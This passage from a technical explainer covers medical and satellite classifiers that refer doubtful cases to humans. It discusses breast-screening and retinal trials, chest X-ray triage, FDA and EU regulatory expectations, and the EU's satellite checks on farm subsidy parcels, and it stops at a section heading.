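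The safety net provides the most direct evidence of what happens when software prompts a radiologist to look again. The alert appeared for 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women turned out to have breast cancer. They rejected the alert in the other 1,156 cases, and the study could not yet determine how many of those women also had breast cancer.

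The published comparison covers all the women in each group together, so it is less informative about the examinations on which the software gave no opinion. Radiologists also had some information from the AI when they read those examinations. In the AI group, they found cancer in about 0.13 per 1,000 of the examinations tagged as normal and in 15.7 per 1,000 of the others. A missing tag therefore indicated that cancer was far more likely than in a tagged examination, although the software had offered no diagnosis.

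The main weakness of PRAIM is that radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read examinations tagged as normal and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI software at first lacked a convenient zoom function. Before correction for these choices, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.0 in the other group, and 44.5 recalls per 1,000, compared with 38.4. The researchers then gave more weight to examinations that could equally have fallen into either group, which widened the gap in cancers and removed the excess of recalls. Several checks showed no sign of remaining bias, but the reassuring result on recalls depends on this correction.

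Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. The programme would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group. Those 20 include only the cancers that radiologists found in examinations tagged as normal, which they typically read in 16 seconds. Any cancers they overlooked there would appear only in later years.

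### A randomized trial in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial, the trial of 105,934 women mentioned earlier, avoided self-selection because a computer randomly assigned women to screening with AI or to ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in the AI group. Software scored each examination from 1 to 10, and each score was meant to cover about a tenth of examinations. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, and at the end of each reading they turned on marks that showed suspicious areas.

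MASAI tested whether a hospital can safely give less human attention to the cases that software rates as low-risk. It did not test a failure detector, because the software wasn't withholding doubtful answers. The design also relied on radiologists changing their behaviour in response to the scores, which simulations leave out. The researchers wanted a low score to make radiologists less inclined to raise false alarms, and a high score to make them less likely to overlook a cancer.

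| Result | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among the recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Under the protocol, radiologists were to recall women whose examinations the software ranked in the most suspicious 1% or so, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They used their own judgment and recalled only 38.9% of these women. If they had recalled all of them, the AI group would have had many more false alarms.

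The last row of the table comes from the trial's final results, published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some interval cancers are new and fast-growing, but others are silent errors, cancers that the screening missed. In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, the trial's senior author, Kristina Lång, calls the rate of interval cancers a very good substitute measure for deaths from breast cancer.

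The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could explain the difference. The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was its purpose. Screening with AI found 80.5% of all cancers detected by the end of follow-up, compared with 73.8% for double reading.

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have caused harm. Chance may also have put more women with cancer in the AI group. The trial therefore gives good evidence that halving the human readings of most mammograms did not increase interval cancers, and weaker evidence that it reduced them.

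### When nobody reads the cases the AI clears

In both PRAIM and MASAI, at least one radiologist read every examination. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports a Spanish trial that applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. In one, software cleared the low-risk examinations by itself and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The other was ordinary double reading, so radiologists also read the examinations that the software cleared. This makes the design well suited to finding the errors of rule-out software.

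The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the strategy raised cancer detection by over 15% and recalls by about 14%. MASAI largely avoided such an increase in recalls. In Denmark, recalls fell by 20.5% after AI was introduced, according to figures cited in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, which argues that the benefit depends on both the software and its place in the screening process.

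An examination that the AI clears can still contain a cancer. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 past examinations, which estimated that AI triage could cut human reading by about 70% but would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

### When referral means a journey

Screening programmes in Sweden and Germany have a radiologist ready to read any case the software leaves undecided. The clinics in Thailand where Google tested software for detecting diabetic retinopathy had no specialist on site to do this. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Emma Beede and colleagues, 2020) describes the results. Nurses at 11 clinics photographed patients' eyes, and the software was supposed to give a result within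 minutes. Patients had previously waited weeks for a specialist's reading.

The software rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images, or 21%, because they did not meet its quality standard. Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken properly, so photographs often came out blurred or with dark patches. Under the original rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see an eye specialist at another site. For some this meant a long trip and a day off work, even if they had no sign of disease, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

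Strict rejection probably prevented some errors on poor images. But the designers had treated referral as the safe choice, and a patient who can't make the journey may get no diagnosis. The team later changed the procedure so that a specialist looked at the rejected images and the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel.

Better equipment and a nearby reviewer make rejection much less of a burden. In MASAI, all the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines, and the software failed to score 368 examinations, or 0.7%. The clinic used ordinary double reading for nearly all of them.

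### Sending each case to the better judge

A detector that considers only the classifier's confidence can refer a case to someone who is even less likely to get it right. *Learned deferral* tries to avoid this by comparing the two. Write a(s) for the classifier's accuracy on past cases with score s, h(s) for clinicians' accuracy on the same cases, c for the cost of a referral and L for the cost of an error. The rule is then:

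**refer if h(s) − a(s) > c / L**

This is Chow's rule for fallible reviewers, using accuracies measured on past cases instead of chances of error. Suppose that for one range of scores the classifier was right 90% of the time and radiologists 96%, while for another range the figures were 70% and 65%. If an error is as bad as 100 referrals, the hospital should refer the first group and let the classifier answer the second. An ordinary confidence threshold would be more likely to do the reverse. For the second group, though, another option, such as a further scan, may be better than relying on either the classifier or the radiologists.

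Google DeepMind's CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns such a rule from the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis in each past case. It doesn't need the images, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product without access to the product's internal workings. On past mammograms from the United Kingdom, it reduced false alarms by 25% compared with double reading, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

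These figures come from a simulation, which has the weakness already described. CoDoC learns h(s) from decisions that clinicians made in their ordinary work, but in use it would send them a different mix of cases, and they would know that the AI had handed those cases back. A hospital would have to measure the clinicians' accuracy again under those conditions. Errors that the AI made with high confidence would also still go undetected, because the rule relies on the AI's own score.

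### Referral load and staff time

The staff time that a system needs depends on how many cases it refers and how long each one takes:

time per image = (1 − coverage) × time per referred image + coverage × time spent checking an answered image

The last term is zero if nobody checks the cases the classifier answers on its own. In PRAIM it was above zero because radiologists also read the examinations that the software tagged as normal. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these and 67 seconds on any other. Of every 1,000 examinations in the AI group, 594 were tagged as normal, so one reader needed about 6.4 hours for these and 7.6 hours for the other 406. Leaving the tagged ones unread would remove 59% of the examinations but only 46% of the reading time, because they are the ones radiologists read fastest.

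The hardest work, discussing difficult cases, may not shrink. MASAI cut the number of readings by 44%, but the two groups held almost the same number of consensus meetings. In ScreenTrustCAD, the number of cases needing arbitration rose. A department that reduced its staff in proportion to the fall in readings could have too few people for these discussions.

Referral load can also change suddenly. Suppose a hospital takes 200 scans a day, its detector refers 20% of them, and a careful review takes ten minutes. Reviewing the 40 referred scans takes 6.7 hours, about one radiologist's working day. If the hospital then installs a new scanner whose images lower the confidence scores, the detector might refer 35% of scans at the same threshold. Those 70 scans would take 11.7 hours to review. With one radiologist, about 30 scans would be left over each day, and after two working weeks 300 patients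 would be waiting. Unless the hospital found more reviewers, it would have to accept the delay or lower the threshold, which would let more silent errors through.

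## What must be shown before a medical classifier with a detector is put to use?

No medical device rule in the United States or the European Union sets a minimum share of errors that a failure detector must catch. Regulators expect the manufacturer to say what its product is for, set performance goals, justify them and show that the product meets them. A detector that catches 60% of errors might be good enough for software that only reorders a radiologist's queue, but not for software that clears scans without anyone reading them.

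### The detector as a risk control

Manufacturers in both markets usually follow ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices. Under this standard, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The manufacturer lists the ways its device could hurt someone, estimates each risk, reduces those it considers unacceptable and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, because the standard contains no numerical limits. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends the standard and its companion document on AI, AAMI CR34971.

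The standard ranks safer design above protective measures, and protective measures above warnings. A more accurate classifier is a safer design, and a detector that withholds doubtful answers is a protective measure. A confidence score displayed beside an answer is closer to a warning, since it helps only if the doctor reads and acts on it.

The manufacturer has to verify two things about every such measure: that the device really contains it, and that it reduces the risk. A detector that scores every image and refers those below the threshold passes the first check even if its scores are random. The second check requires data on the errors it catches and on what reviewers do with them:

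remaining error rate = e × (1 − d × r)

The share of scans that still end in an error after review is e(1 − dr), where e is the classifier's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the detector flags, and r is the share of flagged errors that the reviewer corrects. Suppose a classifier misses a finding on 1% of scans, the detector flags 60% of these misses, and reviewers correct 90% of those flagged. Then 0.46% of scans still end with a missed finding. If the detector flags only 30% of the misses at another hospital, 0.73% of scans there do, so a test at one hospital doesn't verify that the detector and review will reduce errors as much at another.

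ISO 14971 also requires the manufacturer to look for new risks that the measure creates. Reviewers may change correct answers to wrong ones, and referred patients may wait longer. In the experiment with 259 clinicians, some may have taken a withheld answer as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. Faults can also create risks. For example, if the software lost a referral flag on its way to the hospital's image archive, a doubtful scan could look like a cleared one.

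### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's 2025 guidance is still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finalizing it was one of the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. A year earlier, the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put it on the second-priority list. Even the final version will consist of recommendations, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law.

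Several of the recommendations apply directly to a classifier with a detector.

| Part of the system | What the manufacturer should provide |
|---|---|
| Confidence score | An explanation of any calibration, and information on the uncertainty of the outputs |
| Threshold | The reasons for choosing it, who can change it, and how users can see the current setting |
| Image-quality check | The share of images it rejects, and an analysis that assumes the classifier would have got them all wrong |
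| Test data | Images from hospitals that supplied no development data, with results by scanner, site and patient group |
| Reviewers | Tests of people working with the device, if they make the final decision |

The FDA suggests that testing at at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate. This recommendation addresses the drop in performance that the benchmarks found at new hospitals. The FDA also warns that heatmaps and other explanations can seriously mislead users, so manufacturers should test those too.

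The advice on quality checks comes with an example of two phone apps that detect a skin disease. Both use the same classifier, but one rejects more images as too poor to analyze. Suppose 200 patients have the disease and the classifier recognizes it in 160 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. The stricter app rejects 40 of the 200 images, including 30 that the classifier would have misclassified. It then finds 150 cases among the remaining 160, so its sensitivity appears to be 94%. If the 40 rejected images count as missed cases, its sensitivity is 75%.

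A failure detector can create the same illusion because it is meant to remove hard cases. The accuracy of the accepted answers therefore means little unless we also know the coverage and the results for the patients whose cases the detector referred.

For software that helps clinicians interpret images, the main evidence usually comes from a *reader study*, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the software. For more autonomous software, the classifier's own accuracy matters more. An answer-or-refer system decides some cases alone and leaves others to people, so it makes sense for its manufacturer to provide both kinds of evidence. Clinicians in the reader study should know that the software referred the case to them, as they would in practice.

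The American rules are weaker on monitoring devices after sale. The FDA expects performance to change as patients and equipment change, and advises manufacturers to watch for such changes. But many devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The agency generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan for these devices. It can require one for a new type of device, or as a condition of approval for devices that go through its most demanding review.

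The agency also seems undecided about what manufacturers should measure. Yoo and Bailey, in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, describe a request for advice, open until December 2025, on which metrics to use and which changes should trigger an investigation. For a detector, the easiest metric is the referral rate. This rate would change if a new scanner lowered the confidence scores, but not if the scanner made more answers wrong while the scores stayed high. A hospital would notice those errors only if a human reader checked some of the accepted images.

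A manufacturer that finds a problem may want to move a threshold or retrain the classifier. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a final FDA guidance, explains how to get such changes approved in advance. The plan describes each change, how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and what effect it could have. Once the FDA authorizes the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan could, for example, cover resetting thresholds for each new hospital. If it allows retraining the classifier, it should also provide for retesting the detector, because the new classifier may make different errors.

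According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), the FDA revised its guidance in January 2026 on which decision-support programs are exempt from device regulation, and removed automation bias from the factors it considers. Software that analyzes medical images is still not exempt. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI, which would include many vision-language models. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper suggests stricter scrutiny for devices with more autonomy or greater clinical significance, but it is not policy.

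### How autonomous retinal screening won authorization

In April 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It checks for more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites. Staff with four hours of training took the photographs, and a specialist reading center graded separate, more detailed images.

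The system first checks whether the photographs are good enough, and prompts for new ones if they are not. Of the 852 people with a grade from the reading center, 33 never received a result because their images remained too poor. Ten of the 33 had the disease. Among the others, the system found 173 of 198 cases, or 87%.

If the ten count as missed, sensitivity falls to 173/208, or 83%, which is below the trial's goal of 85%. But nobody told those ten people that their eyes were healthy. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a patient without a result should always have an immediate retest or a referral to an eye specialist. If all ten had gone to a specialist who found the disease, 183 of the 208 cases, or 88%, would have been detected. The benefit of withholding an answer depended on whether those patients kept their appointments, as it did in the Thai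 clinics.

A later system, AEYE-DS, had different goals. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three trials in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. The table uses results from the first, and its ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | IDx-DR | AEYE-DS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity goal | 85% | 82% |
| Sensitivity measured | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) | 93.0% (83.3–97.2%) |
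| Specificity goal | 82.5% | 87% |
| Specificity measured | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) | 91.4% (88.2–93.7%) |
| Patients who received a result | 96.1% | 99.1% |

The FDA's draft now advises against relying on the measured value alone, because doing so ignores chance. A manufacturer can instead compare the lower end of the confidence interval with the goal. AEYE-DS passes this test for both sensitivity and specificity. IDx-DR passes only for specificity, as its interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%. A goal of 85% is therefore not necessarily stricter than one of 82%, because strictness also depends on which value the manufacturer compares with the goal.

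The FDA's authorization of IDx-DR also created rules for later devices of the same type. Their makers must report sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results, all with confidence intervals. They must also measure how results vary between operators and cameras, train the operators and warn users about the device's limits. The rules set no minimum for any of the accuracy figures.

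One of the required figures measures how reliable a negative result is. In the IDx-DR trial, 581 people got a negative result, and 25 of them (4.3%) had the disease. For AEYE-DS, the share was about 1.1%. Part of the difference arose because the disease was more common among the people in the IDx-DR analysis (24%) than in the AEYE-DS trial (12%). If 12% of the people in the IDx-DR analysis had had the disease, about 2% of those with a negative result would have had it.

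The FDA accepted the risk of missed cases partly because the disease progresses slowly, so a later screening may find it. The system also recognized 37 of the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight. A hospital can't assume the same safety margin for a chest X-ray, which may show a collapsed lung or an early cancer.

Repeating a photograph gives little protection against the system's own mistakes. In a separate test, staff photographed 24 people ten times each, and the results agreed 99.6% of the time. This shows that the system is consistent, but it can still give the same wrong result each time a person is photographed.

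### The European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, places software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An independent organization, called a notified body, must assess the software before it is sold. The regulation requires a diagnostic device to be accurate enough for its purpose and the manufacturer to state the limits of that accuracy, but it doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. Unlike the FDA under the 510(k) route, it requires every device to have a plan for collecting data after sale.

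The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also explicitly calls for them to remain aware of automation bias. It doesn't require a person to check every answer, so it doesn't rule out software that clears some scans by itself.

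Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but doesn't define "appropriate" with a number. The manufacturer must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use, and could satisfy the wording by publishing only the classifier's average accuracy. A hospital that relies on a detector also needs the selective risk and the coverage.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The original text of the Act applies them from August 2, 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

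### Clearing normal chest X-rays

In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European class IIb certification for ChestLink, allowing the software to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. ChestLink is an answer-or-refer system that writes a report only when it is highly confident that an X-ray shows nothing abnormal, and refers all others to a radiologist.

Danish researchers soon tested the idea by running ChestLink on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals (Plesner et al., 2023, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*). It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, including one with a critical finding. Its sensitivity was 99.1%, compared with about 72% for the radiologists' original reports. But of the 130 X-rays it cleared, about one in 13 was abnormal.

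*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), a Danish study of 1,961 X-rays, compared how serious the misses were when a commercial program and radiologists' reports missed the same number of abnormal X-rays, 158 each. Of the program's misses, 27 were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. A manufacturer therefore can't show that its software is as safe as radiologists just by showing that it misses no more abnormal X-rays than they do. At stricter settings, the program made no more critical misses than the radiologists.

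The largest of these tests was a British *silent trial*, in which the software ran on live cases but the people giving care did not see its answers. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program for a year at five National Health Service hospital sites. It processed 63,083 X-rays of adults and classified 12,422 (20%) as normal. Its sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 97% and its specificity was 35%, so it cleared only about a third of the normal ones.

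The software and the radiologists' reports agreed that about 11,700 X-rays were normal. The software also cleared roughly 750 X-rays whose reports had apparently described something abnormal. In 412 of these cases the disagreement was not real, because the language software that sorted the written reports had mislabeled them. Experts reviewed the rest and counted 31 clinically significant misses, most of them subtle or overlapping lesions.

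Storey and colleagues report a rate of significant misses of 0.05%, which is 31 of all 63,083 X-rays. The rate is five times as high among the X-rays that the software called normal.

| Compared with | Number of X-rays | Share with a significant miss | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All X-rays | 63,083 | 0.05% | The burden on the whole service |
| X-rays called normal | 12,422 | 0.25% | The risk in an X-ray that nobody would read |

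A claim that hospitals can safely leave cleared X-rays unread should rest on the second figure, about one in 400. This is the selective risk at 20% coverage, counting only significant misses as errors. The first figure's denominator includes 50,661 X-rays that a radiologist would read anyway. If the software had cleared only 631 X-rays, 1% of the total, and still made 31 significant misses, the first figure would still be 0.05%, although about one in 20 of the cleared X-rays would contain a significant finding.

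A hospital can use the 0.05% in planning to estimate how many such misses to expect. For 100,000 X-rays a year, it would be about 49. A manufacturer should therefore publish both figures, along with the coverage that connects them.

Leaving the cleared X-rays unread would have saved 12,422 readings but led to 31 significant misses, or about 400 readings saved for each miss. By Chow's rule, this is worthwhile only if one such miss is less bad than having to do 400 readings. A hospital might reasonably decide that a missed lung cancer is worse than 400 readings. It could then have the software clear only the X-rays it is most confident about, which would save fewer readings.

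The true number of misses may also be higher than 31. The experts reviewed cases in which the software and the report disagreed, so a cancer missed in both would count as a correct all-clear. A hospital could look for such cases by asking a second radiologist to read a random sample of the X-rays that both labelled normal, or by checking later records for new diagnoses.

### What a silent trial can show

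A silent trial has a big advantage over a test on a public collection because it includes the hospital's own blurred images, odd positions and old equipment. It can also reveal technical faults, such as scans that never reach the software. Since nobody acts on the answers, a mistake can't harm a patient.

The hospital can record every answer and confidence score from a classifier with a detector, then calculate the coverage and selective risk at each threshold. It can do this separately for each scanner and site before choosing a threshold. The British trial covered five sites, but an average over all five could hide one where the software does badly.

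A silent trial can't measure how people respond to the software. Radiologists can't come to depend on answers they never see, and those who receive a referred case don't know that the software marked it as doubtful. In the German and Swedish breast-screening studies, clinicians saw the software's output. Before a hospital lets the software clear any scans alone, it would therefore need a further supervised stage in which radiologists see the software's answers but still read every scan.

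### The dispute over reading without a radiologist

In April 2026, the head of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, said it could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulation permitted. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that he expected major savings and considered AI better than people at spotting breast cancer. Demand for chest X-rays is causing delays in many health systems, and Storey and colleagues make the more modest case that setting aside nearly a fifth of the X-rays could help radiologists reach the urgent ones sooner.

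Developers of retinal screening systems argue that the alternative is often no examination. Abràmoff and colleagues write that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. They also cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients directly found only 33% to 73% of the cases that a reading center would find. Staff of the companies behind IDx-DR and AEYE-DS helped write the trial reports, but this argument doesn't depend on the companies' accuracy figures.

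Radiologists' organizations have been the main opponents of autonomous AI in radiology. In 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that the agency probably could not assure the safety of such AI without stricter testing and surveillance.

Software can also be right about its own task and still miss a condition that needs diagnosis. In the IDx-DR trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The system sent five of them to a specialist because it reported retinopathy, but it did not flag the other six. A failure detector would not have helped, because "no retinopathy" may have been the correct answer. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray for pneumonia may notice a broken rib, but software would report it only if its developers had included fractures.

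The case for autonomous reading is therefore stronger for retinal screening in primary care than for chest X-rays in a hospital. Diabetic retinopathy usually progresses slowly, patients should return for another test, and many would otherwise not be tested at all. Even so, the authorized systems aren't widely used. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who sell a competing product, say that the first two authorized systems account for less than 0.1% of diabetic eye screenings in the United States.

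A hospital with a backlog of chest X-rays can have radiologists read them all but leave the ones the software cleared until last. In the British trial, radiologists would still have found all 31 of the software's significant misses, but later. The hospital would save no reading time, but patients with X-rays flagged as abnormal would wait less.

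## What must be shown before a satellite classifier is relied on?

No regulator approves satellite classifiers the way the FDA authorizes a retinal screening system, so what a developer has to show depends on who will use the map and for what. EU law sets out how governments must test the software that monitors farm payments. Scientists who publish land-cover maps follow a voluntary protocol. The organizations that issue flood, fire and deforestation alerts mostly decide for themselves how to mark doubtful results.

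### Farm payments in green, yellow and red

The European Union subsidizes farmers for the land they farm, on conditions such as growing the crop they declared. Before 2023, national paying agencies checked about 5% of farmers, using one or two satellite images and farm visits, according to EuroGeographics' *Use of Sentinel images for the new CAP monitoring system* (2023), a presentation from an EU-funded project to modernize these checks. Since January 2023, every member state has had to run an *Area Monitoring System*, which uses Europe's Sentinel satellites to follow all declared parcels of land through the year. Ireland has about 1.1 million such parcels, according to the Irish Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine's *Area Monitoring System (AMS)* (2021). Sentinel-1's radar works through cloud and can reveal abrupt changes such as ploughing. Sentinel-2's camera is better for studying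 the plants but needs clear skies.

The software gives each parcel a coloured flag. The last column shows what the flags meant for Irish farmers in 2025, according to the Irish Farmers Journal.

| Flag | Meaning | Consequence for the farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The parcel appears to meet the conditions | Payment, with no notice |
| Yellow | The results are inconclusive | Payment, with no notice |
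| Red | The parcel appears to break a condition | A notice, a chance to reply and possibly a lower payment |

A yellow flag resembles a referral, but the parcel goes back to the software for more processing, and the farmer is paid if the doubt remains. By Chow's rule, this is reasonable if investigating a doubtful parcel costs more than the expected loss from paying for it wrongly. Other countries may handle doubt differently. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1173* (2022) obliges them to tell farmers about failed conditions but lets them choose whether to report inconclusive results. The EuroGeographics presentation describes agencies asking farmers for more evidence, usually photographs stamped with the location, and warns that farmers won't tolerate too many requests.

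An Irish farmer who received a red flag could accept the finding, dispute it or withdraw the parcel from the claim. The department planned three rounds of notices for the summer of 2025. The first, about possible buildings and roads, gave farmers 14 days to reply. Later rounds dealt with wrong crops and land with no sign of farming. Farmers could send photographs through an app, and an inspector could visit if the matter was still unclear.

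The EU regulation lets farmers correct a claim after a red flag, up to a deadline. But when only photographs can verify a condition and the farmer sends none, the agency must treat the condition as unmet. A missing photograph can therefore cost a farmer money, while an inconclusive satellite image in Ireland does not.

### Learning from the farmers' own declarations

The system grew out of trials that began in 2018. In 2019, 15 paying agencies in Belgium, Denmark, Italy, Malta and Spain used satellite monitoring for some of their payments, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *Use satellites to monitor climate rules on farms*. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, had written guidance for agencies that wanted to replace on-the-spot checks with satellite monitoring.

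Devos, Lemoine and colleagues (2018) describe a test on 114,477 Danish parcels in *Technical guidance on the decision to go for substitution of OTSC*. They trained five neural networks, each on a different fifth of the parcels, to recognize ten groups of crops from weekly radar averages between April and August, using the farmers' declarations as labels. Every parcel therefore received predictions from the four networks that had not trained on it. Each network's predictions matched about 93% of the declarations. In the run they report in detail, the agreement was about 96% for grassland but only about 60% for potatoes.

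For 4,456 parcels, all four predictions were the same and contradicted the farmer. The guidance suggests agencies could reassign such parcels to the crop the networks predicted. But networks trained on the same kind of data can make the same mistake, as ensembles of medical classifiers can, so an agency would do well to visit a sample of these fields before deciding that the farmers were wrong.

### The limits proposed in 2018

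Devos and colleagues proposed limits for two kinds of error. A *false red* is a flag on a farmer who has followed the rules, and a *false green* is a pass for one who has not. False reds should affect no more than 5% of compliant cases. False greens should in principle affect no more than 5% of non-compliant cases, but the guidance allowed 10–20% at first because agencies had little experience with the method.

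The looser limit therefore applied to false greens, which Devos and colleagues thought farmers were unlikely to complain about. Farmers who lose money because of a false red will probably appeal.

They illustrate the calculation with 3,856 parcels that inspectors in one member state had also visited:

| | Visit confirmed the crop | Visit found a problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confirmed the crop | 3,593 | 6 | 3,599 |
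| Classifier found a problem | 216 | 41 | 257 |
| Total | 3,809 | 47 | 3,856 |

The false-red rate was 216/3,809, or 5.7%, just above the limit. The false-green rate was 6/47, or 12.8%. With only 47 problem parcels, the true false-green rate could plausibly be from 6% to 25%, so the test can't show whether the classifier met even the looser limit. Only one in 600 of the parcels it passed had a problem, mainly because problems were rare.

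The guidance claims that a 5% limit on false reds would give fewer than one in 20 "non-compliant farmers" a reason to appeal. If that phrase means farmers whom the system calls non-compliant, the guidance's own example contradicts the claim. Of the 257 parcels that the classifier flagged, 216 were compliant, so 84% of the flags were wrong. The 5% limit applies to all compliant cases, which far outnumber the non-compliant ones. An agency that cut payments on red flags alone would mostly penalize compliant farmers, so the right to reply is essential.

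The guidance also contains a 2% threshold, which applies to the official register of parcels rather than to the classifier. The register records how much land in each parcel qualifies for payment. Devos and colleagues argue that if it overstated or understated the total eligible area by more than 2%, nobody could trust the payments, however well the classifier recognized crops. The classifier can't correct the register accurately, because its images are too coarse. A square one-hectare field covers 10 by 10 Sentinel-2 pixels, and 36 of those 100 lie along the edge, where they may include part of a road or a neighbour's crop.

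When a parcel is too small to check by satellite, Devos and colleagues advise agencies to work out first whether uncertainty about it could change a payment. Under the rules of the time, a farm with less than 10 hectares of arable land didn't have to grow several crops. One farm in their examples declared 9.96 hectares of arable land and had a 470-square-metre patch of grassland, too small to check by satellite. If the patch was really arable, the farm would have more than 10 hectares and lose its exemption, so the patch still needed checking. On a farm with 5 hectares of arable land, an agency could ignore the same patch for this purpose. A threshold based only on the classifier's confidence would treat the two patches alike.

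### The yearly test of the system

EU law now requires each country to test its monitoring system every year. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/149* (2026), which applies from January 2026, countries must compare the system's decisions on a representative sample of parcels with conclusive images from the same year or, when needed, with findings from a visit. They must report wrong decisions in hectares and count both the parcels that the system flagged and those that still broke a condition after the deadline for corrections.

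A country that finds deficiencies must propose remedies. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/148* (2026), the European Commission demands a formal action plan if a serious deficiency shows no improvement in the second consecutive year. Neither regulation sets a sample size or a maximum error rate. The percentages in the 2018 guidance were expectations for countries preparing to adopt the system, not legal limits.

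Measuring errors in hectares makes sense for payments by area, because a mistake about a large field costs more than one about a small plot. But 500 hectares of errors could mean that the agency overpaid some farmers or wrongly refused others. A country would have to report false greens separately to know how many silent errors it was making.

The 2026 rules also narrowed the test. Under the earlier rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1172* (2022), the test covered every condition attached to a payment, including those satellites couldn't check. To reduce farm visits, the test now covers only conditions that satellites or location-stamped photographs can check, and the rest are left to each country's ordinary controls. A good result in the yearly test therefore doesn't mean that farmers are meeting all the conditions.

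Before these changes, the EuroGeographics presentation reported that agencies lacked reference data, meaning parcels whose true use was known. Without such data, they could not measure a method's reliability or compare two methods. Farmers' declarations provide plenty of training examples for common crops, but too few for rare crops and none for forbidden practices. The presentation also suggested that agencies found it hard to set the thresholds between the flags and chose them somewhat arbitrarily. Even the definition of a small parcel varied from one Sentinel-2 pixel to eight. The parcels checked in the yearly tests could supply the missing reference data if countries ran competing methods on the same parcels.

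### Testing a map with a sample

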